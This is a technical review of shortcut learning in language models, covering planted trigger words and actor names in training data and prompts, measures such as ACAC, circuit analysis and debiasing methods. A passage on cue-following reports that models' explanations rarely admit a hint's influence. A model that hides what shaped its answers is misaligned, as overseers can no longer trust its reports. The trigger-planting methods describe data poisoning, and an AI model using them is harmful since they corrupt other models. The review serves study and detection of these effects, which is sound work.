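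Tang and colleagues could have avoided this uncertainty by reporting accuracy for each class. They could also have used each label as the target in turn and averaged the results to weight both classes equally, but they don't mention doing so. Drops are also larger in a reversed set with only one class than in one where half of the texts have no trigger, so these figures are not on the same scale as most gaps for fine-tuned models.

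### What makes a trigger stronger

Tang and colleagues also varied the triggers and prompts, mostly using the sentence trigger and SST-2. The drop was largest when the trigger came at the end of the text and smallest when its position was random. Repeating a trigger word up to eight times made the drop larger. Different words had similar effects. Rewriting texts in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also worked as a trigger.

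In prompts with eight examples, putting the trigger in one example caused a larger drop than putting it in four. This is the opposite of the result for BERT, whose gap for "honestly" shrank as the word became rarer in training. In both prompt conditions, every example with the trigger had the target label, so a single example may be enough for a model to learn the link. It's less clear why one example would have a larger effect than four, and the difference could be due to chance, since there are no figures for the variation between prompts.

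Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the drop. The three smaller OPT models were most affected with two examples and OPT-13B with four. Selecting prompts for high accuracy on the original reviews did not help, since those prompts left the models just as vulnerable to the trigger.

### Do larger models rely more on triggers?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim and cites several other papers for it. The table shows the drops for the four OPT models, in percentage points.

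| Dataset and trigger | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 5.75 | 0.82 | 8.51 | 20.63 |
| MR, word | 16.22 | 13.65 | 12.54 | 15.57 |
| CR, word | 7.78 | 3.77 | 5.39 | 24.39 |
| SST-2, sentence | 21.83 | 27.36 | 23.61 | 33.72 |
| MR, sentence | 17.48 | 17.39 | 20.07 | 31.15 |
| CR, sentence | 49.76 | 58.56 | 49.19 | 34.58 |

The drop does not rise with every increase in model size in any of the six rows. OPT-13B has the largest drop in four rows, but the smallest for the sentence trigger on CR. The three smaller models show no consistent trend, and from 1.3B to 6.7B the drop rises in three rows and falls in three. Almost all the evidence that size affects the drop in this family therefore comes from OPT-13B.

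OPT-13B could also lose more accuracy than the other models, because it had the highest original accuracy on all three datasets. On the reversed reviews, it was the least accurate of the four in three rows but the most accurate in two. With the word trigger on MR, for example, it got 76.04% right, compared with 66.96% for OPT-1.3B.

With the word trigger, GPT2-base lost an average of 1.04 points and GPT2-large lost 33.71. But GPT2-base was close to chance on the original reviews, and a model that can't learn the task from a prompt may not learn a shortcut from it either. The difference between the models was also much smaller with the sentence trigger on CR, where GPT2-base lost 42.52 points and GPT2-large lost 49.65.

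Results from a different task in the same paper contradict the claim. The models had to find a film director's name in a text. The researchers put a trigger on both sides of that name in the prompt's examples, but around an actor's name in the test texts. When the trigger was a word, the drop shrank from 15.60 points for OPT-1.3B to 6.60 for OPT-13B. Tang and colleagues nevertheless say the trend appears in both kinds of task.

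Model size may affect how strongly trigger words influence a model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models examples with flipped labels, so that positive texts were labelled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. A model that is better at learning links from a prompt may also be better at learning spurious ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation, in which smaller models focus on the most important features, while larger ones cover more features and are therefore easier to distract.

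But a model that learns a link between a trigger and a label may still rely more on other features. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes tests of GPT-3 models with prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models had a strong bias towards predicting labels from sentiment rather than from shallow features such as punctuation. This fits the OPT results with the word trigger, where the models still labelled most of the reversed reviews by their content.

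A trend with model size can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a task that asks whether someone was right to accept a bet. In all ten examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could answer from the outcome without considering the odds. The final question broke this pattern, for instance with a bad bet that won. Small models scored near chance, and many larger ones scored below it, apparently because they had picked up the misleading pattern. But accuracy rose again in Google's largest PaLM models, and GPT-4 did well. Results from models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence about much larger ones.

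The trend can also differ between tasks for the same models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added true but irrelevant negated statements, such as "and green is not red", to SST-2 reviews. The prompts contained no examples, so any link between negation and unfavourable reviews came from earlier training. Accuracy fell by 8.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 4.1 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

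Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in natural language inference. They gave the same models three examples in the prompt and tested them on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, but in which the second did not follow from the first. The 7-billion-parameter model got 75.3% right and the 70-billion-parameter model only 3.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy to 66.2%, so it could evidently do much of the task. These results don't support a general rule about larger models, and neither do those for the fine-tuned Llama models, whose gaps varied too much between runs to rank by size.

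### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 and OPT are base models, trained only to continue text. Developers train current assistants further to follow instructions, and often to reason before answering. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the sentiment test on these newer models, but several researchers have used a similar cue in multiple-choice questions.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, began each prompt with easy questions that had a black square next to the correct answer. They then asked a harder question with the square next to an option that could be wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to the marked option when its original answer was different. For comparison, the last column shows how often models changed their answer when the only addition to the prompt was the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:".

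| Model | Switched to the marked option | Changed after the neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 1.3% |

All eight models followed the square far more often than chance variation would explain. Training for reasoning made no consistent difference, since R1 switched less often than V3 but the Gemini reasoning model switched more often than its non-reasoning counterpart. These rates measure changed answers rather than lost accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy drops reported by Tang and colleagues.

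The square is also a more explicit hint than a word at the end of a review, because it stands next to one answer and a model may reasonably take it as the user's mark. In one response, R1 treated the square as the user's note of the correct option. Some of the switching may therefore be deference to the user.

Models' explanations don't reliably reveal this kind of influence. When models switched to the marked option, R1's explanations mentioned the square's influence in 25% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 3%. Comparing answers with and without the cue can detect the influence even when the explanation omits it.

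Two papers from 2026 still use this design. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* includes it among six kinds of misleading cue, always with the square next to a wrong option in the final question. Gupta, Zhang and Jin, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, use it in a comparison of four methods of training models to give the same answer with and without a cue, tested on small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models.

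Gupta and colleagues argue that tests with only wrong cues miss an important side effect of training, which is that models can also come to discount correct cues. They gave the models suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B", some right and some wrong. After training, correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount suggestions in general rather than judge each one. Tang and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation because it has no test set in which the trigger points to the right label.

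Gupta and colleagues also found a scoring problem similar to that of a single-class reversed set. After one kind of training, the Gemma model answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that often answers D will seem to resist cues pointing to A, B or C, even if it has not learned to ignore them. Much of the apparent improvement for cues placed after the answer options disappeared under a stricter count that corrected for this.

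Examples in a prompt can also make a model rely less on irrelevant features. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on predicting grades from data that included misleading features. Without examples, the Claude models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 predicted less accurately when they reasoned for longer, apparently because they gave weight to the wrong features. With a few examples in the prompt, all the models became more accurate, however long they reasoned. Those examples showed which features actually went with the grade, whereas Tang and colleagues designed theirs so that an irrelevant trigger predicted the label perfectly.

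## Actor names in film reviews

Film reviews usually name an actor, and a classifier could use that name as a cue. Researchers can swap it for another name, whereas adding a word such as "honestly" makes the review longer and can disturb a phrase. Eshuijs and colleagues swapped names in this way to make ActorCorr, a dataset based on reviews from the film website IMDB. After training on a small number of reviews with planted names, a GPT-2 classifier did worse than chance on reviews containing names associated with the wrong label. The researchers also traced much of the effect to particular parts of the model.

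### Three versions of each review

Eshuijs and colleagues used software to find actors' names in the reviews, and replaced each name they wanted to change with a slot that could hold any other name. In the training data, they put one actor's name (e.g. Morgan Freeman) only into positive reviews and another's (e.g. Adam Sandler) only into negative reviews. Below, "good actor" and "bad actor" refer only to this placement.

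The test set has roughly 10,000 reviews, each in three versions that differ only in the actor named: the original actor, the good actor or the bad actor.

The researchers also controlled for gender. Without this control, a positive review could pair Morgan Freeman's name with "her", and the mismatch might affect a model's prediction. Gender could also become a second cue if the good actor were a man and the bad actor a woman. Freeman and Sandler are both men, so gender can't explain a difference between their two versions of a review.

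The table shows the percentage of reviews that the model classified correctly.

| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative reviews | 33.43 | 69.91 | 87.41 |

The cue-kept set contains positive reviews with the good actor and negative reviews with the bad actor. The reversed set contains positive reviews with the bad actor and negative reviews with the good actor.

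### Calculating the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change

Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the harm with the *Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change*, or ACAC. For each class, they subtract the accuracy with the misleading name from the accuracy with the original name. ACAC is the plain average of the two results:

ACAC = ½ [(original − reversed, positive reviews) + (original − reversed, negative reviews)]

For positive reviews the difference is 84.09 − 54.30 = 29.79 points, and for negative reviews it is 69.91 − 33.43 = 36.48 points. The average is 33.1 points. A positive ACAC means the misleading names lowered accuracy, although the word "change" in the metric's name could suggest an increase.

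ACAC is therefore the original-minus-reversed gap with both classes weighted equally. Average accuracy is 92.1% on the cue-kept set, 77.0% on the original set and 43.9% on the reversed set, so the other two gaps, calculated the same way, are 48.2 points for cue-kept minus reversed and 15.1 points for cue-kept minus original.

The reversed score of 43.9% is below chance, even though both classes count equally.

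The good and bad actors' names are about equally strong cues, even though the harm is greater in negative reviews. With the original names, the model labels 84.09% of positive reviews and 30.09% of negative reviews positive, an average of 57.1%. The good actor's name raises this average by 24.6 points to 81.7%, and the bad actor's name lowers it by 23.6 points to 33.4%. The harm differs between the classes because the number of correct answers each name can overturn is different.

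ACAC also includes any damage from the swap itself, for instance when the new name fits the film badly. This damage can't be the main cause here, because swapping in the helpful name raised accuracy by 12.7 points in positive reviews and 17.5 points in negative ones.

### How few training reviews are enough

Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 25, 75 or 250 reviews. The paper gives the middle frequency as 0.03% in one place, but this is evidently a slip, because the paper also states that 72 reviews (0.29%) contained a planted name, and a later passage gives 0.3%.

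The effect at 0.1% is significant on average, but accuracy hardly fell in two of the four runs. So about 25 reviews are sometimes enough for a model to learn the shortcut.

At 0.3%, accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor also varied widely between runs, from 15.67% to 55.89%. If about half of the 10,000 test reviews are negative, the choice of test reviews gives each of these scores a margin of error of less than two points, so almost all of the 40-point range must come from differences between the trained models. If accuracy with the original names was near 70% in each run, the misleading name lowered accuracy by about 14 points in one model and about 54 in another. The ACAC from a single run would therefore be a poor guide to the ACAC of the next.

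Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) also found differences between runs in an earlier experiment with names, described in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* They took names that already occurred mostly in positive or mostly in negative SST-2 training reviews, rather than planting a cue, and inserted them into test reviews. They trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, from ten seeds and left out one with unusually poor accuracy. The other nine models were all between 94% and 95% accurate on ordinary reviews. But their agreement on which reviews changed label after a name swap was close to zero, where zero means chance agreement. Two models with the same gap can therefore make their mistakes on different reviews.

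The planted names had a strikingly large effect for how few there were. By contrast, "honestly" appeared in 30% of the Yelp training reviews at the weakest cue strength, but BERT's gap between the cue-kept and reversed sets was only 2.8 points. This may be partly because "honestly" also occurred with middling ratings, while each actor's name occurred with only one label. The experiments also used different models and numbers of labels, and GPT-2 had probably learned something about the actors before it saw any of these reviews.

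Eshuijs and colleagues also tested names that agreed with the label only 80% or 90% of the time. Such a name can still help a model classify reviews. The model in the table got 77% of the original reviews right, so a name that agrees with the label 80% of the time predicts it about as well as that model did from the rest of the review. But unlike a perfectly reliable name, it also gives the model some counterexamples in training.

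Grunenwald and colleagues later reused ActorCorr with names that matched the review's label 92.5% of the time on average. With ordinary training, ACAC was 0.186 (18.6 points) when they planted names in 5% of the training reviews, 0.160 at 10% and 0.291 at 25%. They present the rise from 10% to 25% as evidence that a model is more likely to use the shortcut when the names are more frequent. The fall from 5% to 10% does not fit that pattern, and it is much larger than the variation between their three runs.

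### Which parts of the model read the name

A gap shows that changing the name changes the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the name affects them. To investigate this, Eshuijs and colleagues examined the *attention heads* of a model trained with the names in 0.3% of its reviews. GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. A head copies information from some words in the text to the places where the model is processing others. A head that copies information from the actor's name could let the name influence the final label.

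The researchers used a method called *path patching*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on two versions of a review that differ only in the actor's name, and save the output of every head.
2. Run one version again, but replace one head's output with the output it had for the other version.
3. Let the replacement affect only a chosen later part of the model, and keep everything else as it was.
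4. Measure how far the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" move towards those for the other version.

If the scores change a lot, that head carries much of the name's effect. This is better evidence than the head's attention to the name, because a head can attend to a word without affecting the answer.

Eshuijs and colleagues found a *circuit* (a group of parts that does a particular job) made up of heads that process the name and shift the model towards a label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and these heads start to shift it towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Replacing the outputs of this circuit alone reproduced 57 to 69% of the accuracy change that came from swapping the name. If the swap lowered accuracy by 30 points, replacing only the circuit's outputs would lower it by about 17 to 21 points.

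They also switched off the heads that respond to the shortcut, which reduced ACAC from about 30 points to 6. The circuit's outputs can produce much of the effect, and removing the heads removes most of it. But the remaining 6 points are an average of 0.8 points in one class and 11.3 in the other, so the repair almost eliminated the harm for one kind of review but left a good deal of it for the other.

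This evidence helps to rule out the possibility that swapped names lowered accuracy only by making reviews read strangely, since we would not then expect a few name-reading heads to account for so much of the change. The researchers also used the heads to build a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces the model's early decisions back to particular words. It could find suspicious names that nobody had thought to test.

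Between 31 and 43% of the accuracy change depends on parts of the model outside the circuit, or on how those parts interact with it. Finding the heads also doesn't explain why one training run produces a strong shortcut while another with just as many planted names produces a weak one. Comparing the same heads in both kinds of run might help explain the difference.

### Training a model to ignore the names

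Switching off heads changes a model after it has learned a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning it, using *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM). In IRM, the training data is divided into groups, called environments, where the cue's reliability differs. The model should then rely on evidence that works equally well in every group.

They made two groups of film reviews. Whenever they planted a name, it agreed with the label 100% of the time in the first group and 85% of the time in the second. Ordinary training mixes the groups and minimises the average error, so a name that is right 92.5% of the time looks very useful. IRM keeps the groups separate and minimises

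Σ [R(Φ) + λ · (slope of R(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

where the sum is over the groups. Here Φ stands for the model's scores, R is its average error in a group, and w is a number that multiplies all the scores. The slope shows whether making every score slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that group. If a model relies heavily on the name, its scores will tend to be too cautious for the group where the name is always right, or too confident for the group where it is sometimes wrong. At least one slope will then differ from zero, and the model pays a penalty. The number λ sets the size of that penalty.

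IRM had worked well with artificial cues. In the test with book reviews, it raised accuracy on reversed texts to 67.2%, from 11.7% with ordinary training. It improved accuracy on reversed texts in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. But it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts that resembled the training data, where the shortcut still worked.

In the actor-name experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT's parameters fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its output into a label. This allows a clean comparison between training methods, but the results may not show how IRM would affect a fully fine-tuned model. Fixing the parameters also leaves less to vary between runs, which may be why the DistilBERT results are much more consistent than those for GPT-2.

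The table compares ordinary training with IRM at the strongest penalty they tried on these reviews, λ = 100.

| | Cue-kept | Original | Reversed | ACAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.870 | 0.759 | 0.574 | 0.186 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.049 |

IRM cuts ACAC by about three-quarters and raises accuracy on the reversed reviews by 9.7 points, but it lowers accuracy on the original reviews by 4.3 points and on the cue-kept reviews by 14.4. On a mixture of cue-kept and reversed reviews, IRM would be more accurate only if more than about 60% were reversed, so it would reduce accuracy if misleading names are uncommon.

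### When the two class gaps cancel

The ACAC of 0.049 also understates the model's sensitivity to the names. The next table shows the original-minus-reversed gap for each class. The last column averages the absolute values of the two gaps.

| Training | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | ACAC | Average size of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
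| IRM, λ = 25 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.049 | 0.100 |

The strongest penalty, λ = 100, leaves larger gaps on average than λ = 50 or λ = 75. When λ rises from 75 to 100, the average size of the gaps grows from 0.063 to 0.100, and the gap for negative reviews grows from 0.124 to 0.148. ACAC still falls to its best value, but only because the gap for positive reviews drops below zero and partly cancels the gap for negative reviews.

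A gap of −0.051 means that positive reviews became easier for the model when Adam Sandler's name replaced the original one, even though his name appeared mostly in negative reviews during training. Grunenwald and colleagues call this a reversed response to the cue. They suggest that DistilBERT's fixed parameters already held stronger associations for one name than for the other, so a single penalty suppressed the names' effects at different rates.

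At λ = 100, Freeman's name makes the model label more negative reviews positive, and Sandler's name makes it label more positive reviews positive, so both shift its predictions towards positive compared with the original names. ACAC is half the difference between these two effects, so it can be close to zero even when both are strong, if they are similar.

ACAC may still be the right measure of the planted link, because that link concerns the difference between the names. An effect that both names share may come from something else, such as the swap itself or the fame of both actors. But a low ACAC would not mean that the model ignored the names. The model still loses 14.8 points on negative reviews when Morgan Freeman's name replaces the original actor's.

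The same pattern appeared when the researchers planted names in 10% or 25% of the training reviews. At λ = 100, the gap for positive reviews was −0.055 at 10% and −0.034 at 25%, while the gap for negative reviews stayed above 0.14. The variation between runs was far too small to explain the negative values.

A milder penalty gave a better result. With names in 25% of the reviews, λ = 50 reduced ACAC from 0.291 to 0.115, and both class gaps shrank without changing sign. Accuracy over all three versions of the reviews rose from 0.717 to 0.728, which is only a little more than the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced accuracy. Choosing the penalty with the lowest ACAC would have missed this setting.

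### What the names meant before training

A famous name carries more associations than a neutral word. GPT-2 learned from a large amount of web text, including news, before anyone trained it on film reviews. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that the largest GPT-2 model, given only the word "Donald", assigned a probability of 70.8% to "Trump" as the next word. They also had language models continue "Donald is a" and the same phrase with other first names, then scored the continuations for negative sentiment. For the smallest GPT-2 model, "Donald" scored 0.591, compared with an average of 0.339 for all names.

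Associations of this kind also affect sentiment classifiers. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped names in online comments and compared the scores. On a scale from −1 to +1, their sentiment model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60. When they put the names of controversial people into ordinary comments, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by 0.36 to 0.42 on average.

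They also point out that a name sometimes belongs to the meaning of a sentence. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. A film review that says an actor "gives his usual performance" could raise a similar problem, because readers may take this as praise for one actor and criticism of another. The swapped review keeps the original's label, which could then be wrong. This probably affects few reviews, since most contain plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion.

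Names also affect the answers of more recent language models. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, chosen so that any of the names would make sense. Seven models were then asked which sentiment each sentence expressed towards the politician. The answers varied with the name in every model and in all six languages tested, although nobody had planted a cue. Replacing the politicians with plausible fictional people made the answers more consistent, but some variation remained. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 models and found that name effects were stronger in larger models and weaker in models trained to follow instructions.

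Changing a name can alter several things at once. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test in which models write about films from their subtitles, includes versions with different names for the main characters. With the new names, average scores fell for all five models tested, and the falls were clearly larger than chance for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper notes that a new name may differ from the old one in familiarity, frequency, cultural associations and how the model splits it into pieces, so the test measures the effect of the whole substitution. ActorCorr does too, because "Morgan Freeman" differs from the original name in more than its link with positive reviews.

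Associations from earlier training probably can't explain most of GPT-2's 33.1-point ACAC. If they could, the names should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every run, but two of the four runs at a frequency of 0.1% showed almost no drop. These associations could still make one name easier to learn as a cue than another, or add a few points to the gap.

Researchers could separate the two influences by training a second model with the actors' roles exchanged, so that Adam Sandler appears in positive reviews and Morgan Freeman in negative ones. If the planted link adds 40 points to the cue-kept-minus-reversed gap, and the older associations add 8 when they agree with the link and subtract 8 when they oppose it, the first model would have a gap of 48 points and the second a gap of 32. Their average, 40 points, estimates the effect of the planted link, and half their difference, 8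 points, estimates the effect of the older associations. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up. Each arrangement would also need many runs if the results varied as much as they did for GPT-2.

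## Capital letters and speaker labels: comparing a kept cue with no cue

Some researchers compare texts that contain the cue with texts that don't, without using a reversed test set. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) did this with film-review sentences from SST-2 and two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. When almost every training sentence followed the cue, both models became much less accurate on sentences without it. But the drops for different cues are hard to compare, partly because one of the cues can never be completely absent.

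### The two cues

One cue was capitalization. Singh put positive training sentences in lowercase and negative ones in capitals. The other was a prefix, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", which depended on the sentence's label.

Capitalization is a surface cue, not a word, so a model that relies on it has not learned a lexical shortcut in the strict sense. The results are still relevant to words, because language models read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and capitals change the tokens. For example, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models split "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". They also found that capitals in otherwise lowercase text draw a model's attention without reliably making its answers more accurate. That effect may not apply here, because Singh capitalized whole sentences.

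### Accuracy as the cue becomes more common

Singh varied the share of training texts that followed the cue from 0% to 99%. When 99% of the texts followed the capitalization cue, Llama's accuracy on the cue-free set fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

The speaker prefix hurt performance less. At 99%, Llama scored about 30 points higher on the cue-kept set than on the cue-free set, so its cue-free accuracy was about 70% if it got almost every cue-kept sentence right. Gemma's cue-free accuracy stayed above 80%.

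### Lowercase text still contains the cue

Unlike a speaker prefix, letter case can't be left out of a sentence. SST-2 was released in lowercase, as *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) notes, and Singh used lowercase as the cue for positive sentences. Unless Singh changed the case of the cue-free sentences, they all had the same lowercase cue as the positive training sentences.

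| Test set | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-kept | lowercase | CAPITALS |
| Cue-free | lowercase | lowercase |
| Reversed | CAPITALS | lowercase |

The cue-free set would then be half cue-kept and half reversed. A model that relied only on letter case would label every sentence in it positive. A course notebook by Christopher Potts counts 444 positive and 428 negative sentences in the development data, so this model would be right on 50.9% of them.

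Llama's 49.0% is close to that, but also close to what guessing would give. Singh does not report accuracy for each class, which would show whether Llama called nearly everything positive. If Gemma got almost every positive sentence right, its 60.2% means it got only about 19% of the negative ones right.

The capitalization test gave the models misleading evidence in about half the sentences, while the speaker test only removed helpful evidence. The larger drop for capitalization therefore doesn't show that capitalization is the stronger cue. Reversed sets for both cues would allow a fairer comparison.

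### Test sets of unequal difficulty

Singh also tested word overlap, a cue that occurs naturally in MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Word overlap is the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. High overlap often goes with the label "entailment", which means the second sentence follows from the first.

It is hard to change the overlap between two sentences without changing their meaning, so researchers usually sort existing pairs by overlap instead of editing them. This can leave one test set harder than the other. The same problem can arise in question answering, where *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) measures reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on questions where a shortcut doesn't apply.

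With 0% bias in training, Llama's gap was already −17.1 points, meaning that it did worse on the cue-kept set. Singh attributes this to a difference in difficulty. At 99% bias the gap was +14.7 points. If the difference in difficulty affects both gaps equally, subtracting one from the other removes it, as with a control model:

14.7 − (−17.1) = 31.8 points

On this reading, the raw gap shows less than half of the shortcut's effect.

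The correction works only if the model trained at 0% learned no link between overlap and label, which is doubtful. Singh built the MNLI training sets with a target fraction of examples that fit the shortcut. Taken literally, a target of 0% means every example contradicted the shortcut, so the model could have learned the opposite one. The 31.8 points would then be the difference between the effects of two opposite shortcuts.

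If the two shortcuts were equally strong, each with effect e, and the test sets differed in difficulty by d, then d + e = 14.7 and d − e = −17.1. This gives e = 15.9 and d = −1.2, so the effect would be half the corrected figure and the two test sets would be almost equally hard. A better control would be a model trained on data in which overlap is equally common under every label.

Earlier results provide no evidence that pairs fitting the shortcut are harder. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on ordinary MNLI data and sorted pairs from a similar dataset by overlap.

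| Overlap | Accuracy on entailment pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| Above 0% and below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

BERT did much better when overlap agreed with the label, the opposite of Llama's result at 0%. However, BERT had probably learned the shortcut from MNLI, so these figures mix the shortcut's effect with any difference in difficulty.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

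A model may register that a text begins with "Speaker 1" without letting this affect its answer. Singh used *linear probes* to try to distinguish registering the label from relying on it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text. The probe gives each number a weight, and together the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

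At every layer, Singh fitted one probe to predict the label and another to predict the cue, then compared their directions using the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them:

CDRE = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖)

Here w_label and w_cue are the two lists of weights, and CDRE is Singh's name for the measure. CDRE is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. For example, it is 0.6 for the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so moving the activations one unit along the cue direction would change the label score by 0.6. If the directions were perpendicular, the same move would not change the label score.

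The cue probe was almost perfectly accurate for the speaker prefix, so both models encoded it. Singh argues that they made less harmful use of it because the cosine was low. In the deeper layers at 99% bias, the cosine was roughly 0.08 to 0.15 for the speaker prefix, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 for capitalization. Accuracy also dropped more for capitalization.

But the measure doesn't separate the cues as well as this suggests. Llama's cosine for word overlap was also about 0.10 to 0.15, although Singh treats overlap as a harmful shortcut and the speaker prefix as a mostly harmless one. Llama lost about 30 points without the speaker prefix, so a low cosine did not mean it ignored the cue.

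In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed individual features inside language models and measured the effect on concepts such as sentiment and tense. The features acted on almost entirely separate parts of the activations, yet changing one often affected several unrelated concepts. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that two features affect separate concepts.

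A high cosine can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues found that probes became less reliable when two concepts in their training data had a correlation above 0.5. At 99% bias the label and the cue almost always occur together, so probes fitted to such texts could point in similar directions whatever the model does. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the probes to texts where the cue is placed at random.

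Probes and fine-tuned models can also favour different cues. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes tests of 37 text features, including capitals and a fixed opening sentence. The researchers trained classifiers on texts in which two features always occurred together, then tested them on texts in which the features conflicted. They ranked the features by how often and how strongly the classifiers favoured each one over its competitors. The rankings for probes and fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. Those probes used the model's activations before fine-tuning, so the result applies only indirectly to Singh's.

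### A suspiciously regular improvement

If the cosine reflects harmful use of a cue, reducing it should make a model more robust. Singh tested this by penalizing a high cosine during training. For comparison, Singh tried Just Train Twice (JTT), which retrains a model with more weight on the texts it first got wrong. The table shows cue-free accuracy at 99% bias, in percent.

| Cue and model | Ordinary training | Cosine penalty | Change | JTT | Change |
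|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization, Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | +10.0 | 67.9 | −1.7 |
| Capitalization, Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | +10.0 | 62.7 | +1.5 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | +10.0 | 81.6 | +1.4 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | +10.0 | 81.6 | +0.3 |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | −0.2 | 88.1 | +2.1 |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | −0.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 |

Singh takes the pattern as evidence that the cosine predicts when a remedy will help. But the penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in four settings and lowered it by exactly 0.2 in the other two. Separate training runs on different models and tasks would almost never agree so closely, whereas the changes from JTT vary, as one would expect. Until someone checks or reproduces these figures, they are poor evidence for the cosine measure.

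### One seed and two training sizes

Singh's main results come from a single seed. An appendix shows curves for three more, but they are labeled "illustrative seed variants" in the legend and there are no numbers for them, so readers can't calculate a variance. The variance matters because gaps can differ widely between runs, as they did with the actors' names. The LessWrong post also reports that, when two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned.

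The figures also come from training sets of different sizes. Singh used 2,000 texts to measure the drop in accuracy between 0% and 99% bias, but 10,000 to compare remedies. With capitalization at 99% bias, Llama's accuracy on texts without the cue after ordinary training is 49.0% with 2,000 training texts and 69.6% with 10,000. For the speaker prefix, Llama's gap is about 30 points with 2,000 texts and 14.0 with 10,000.

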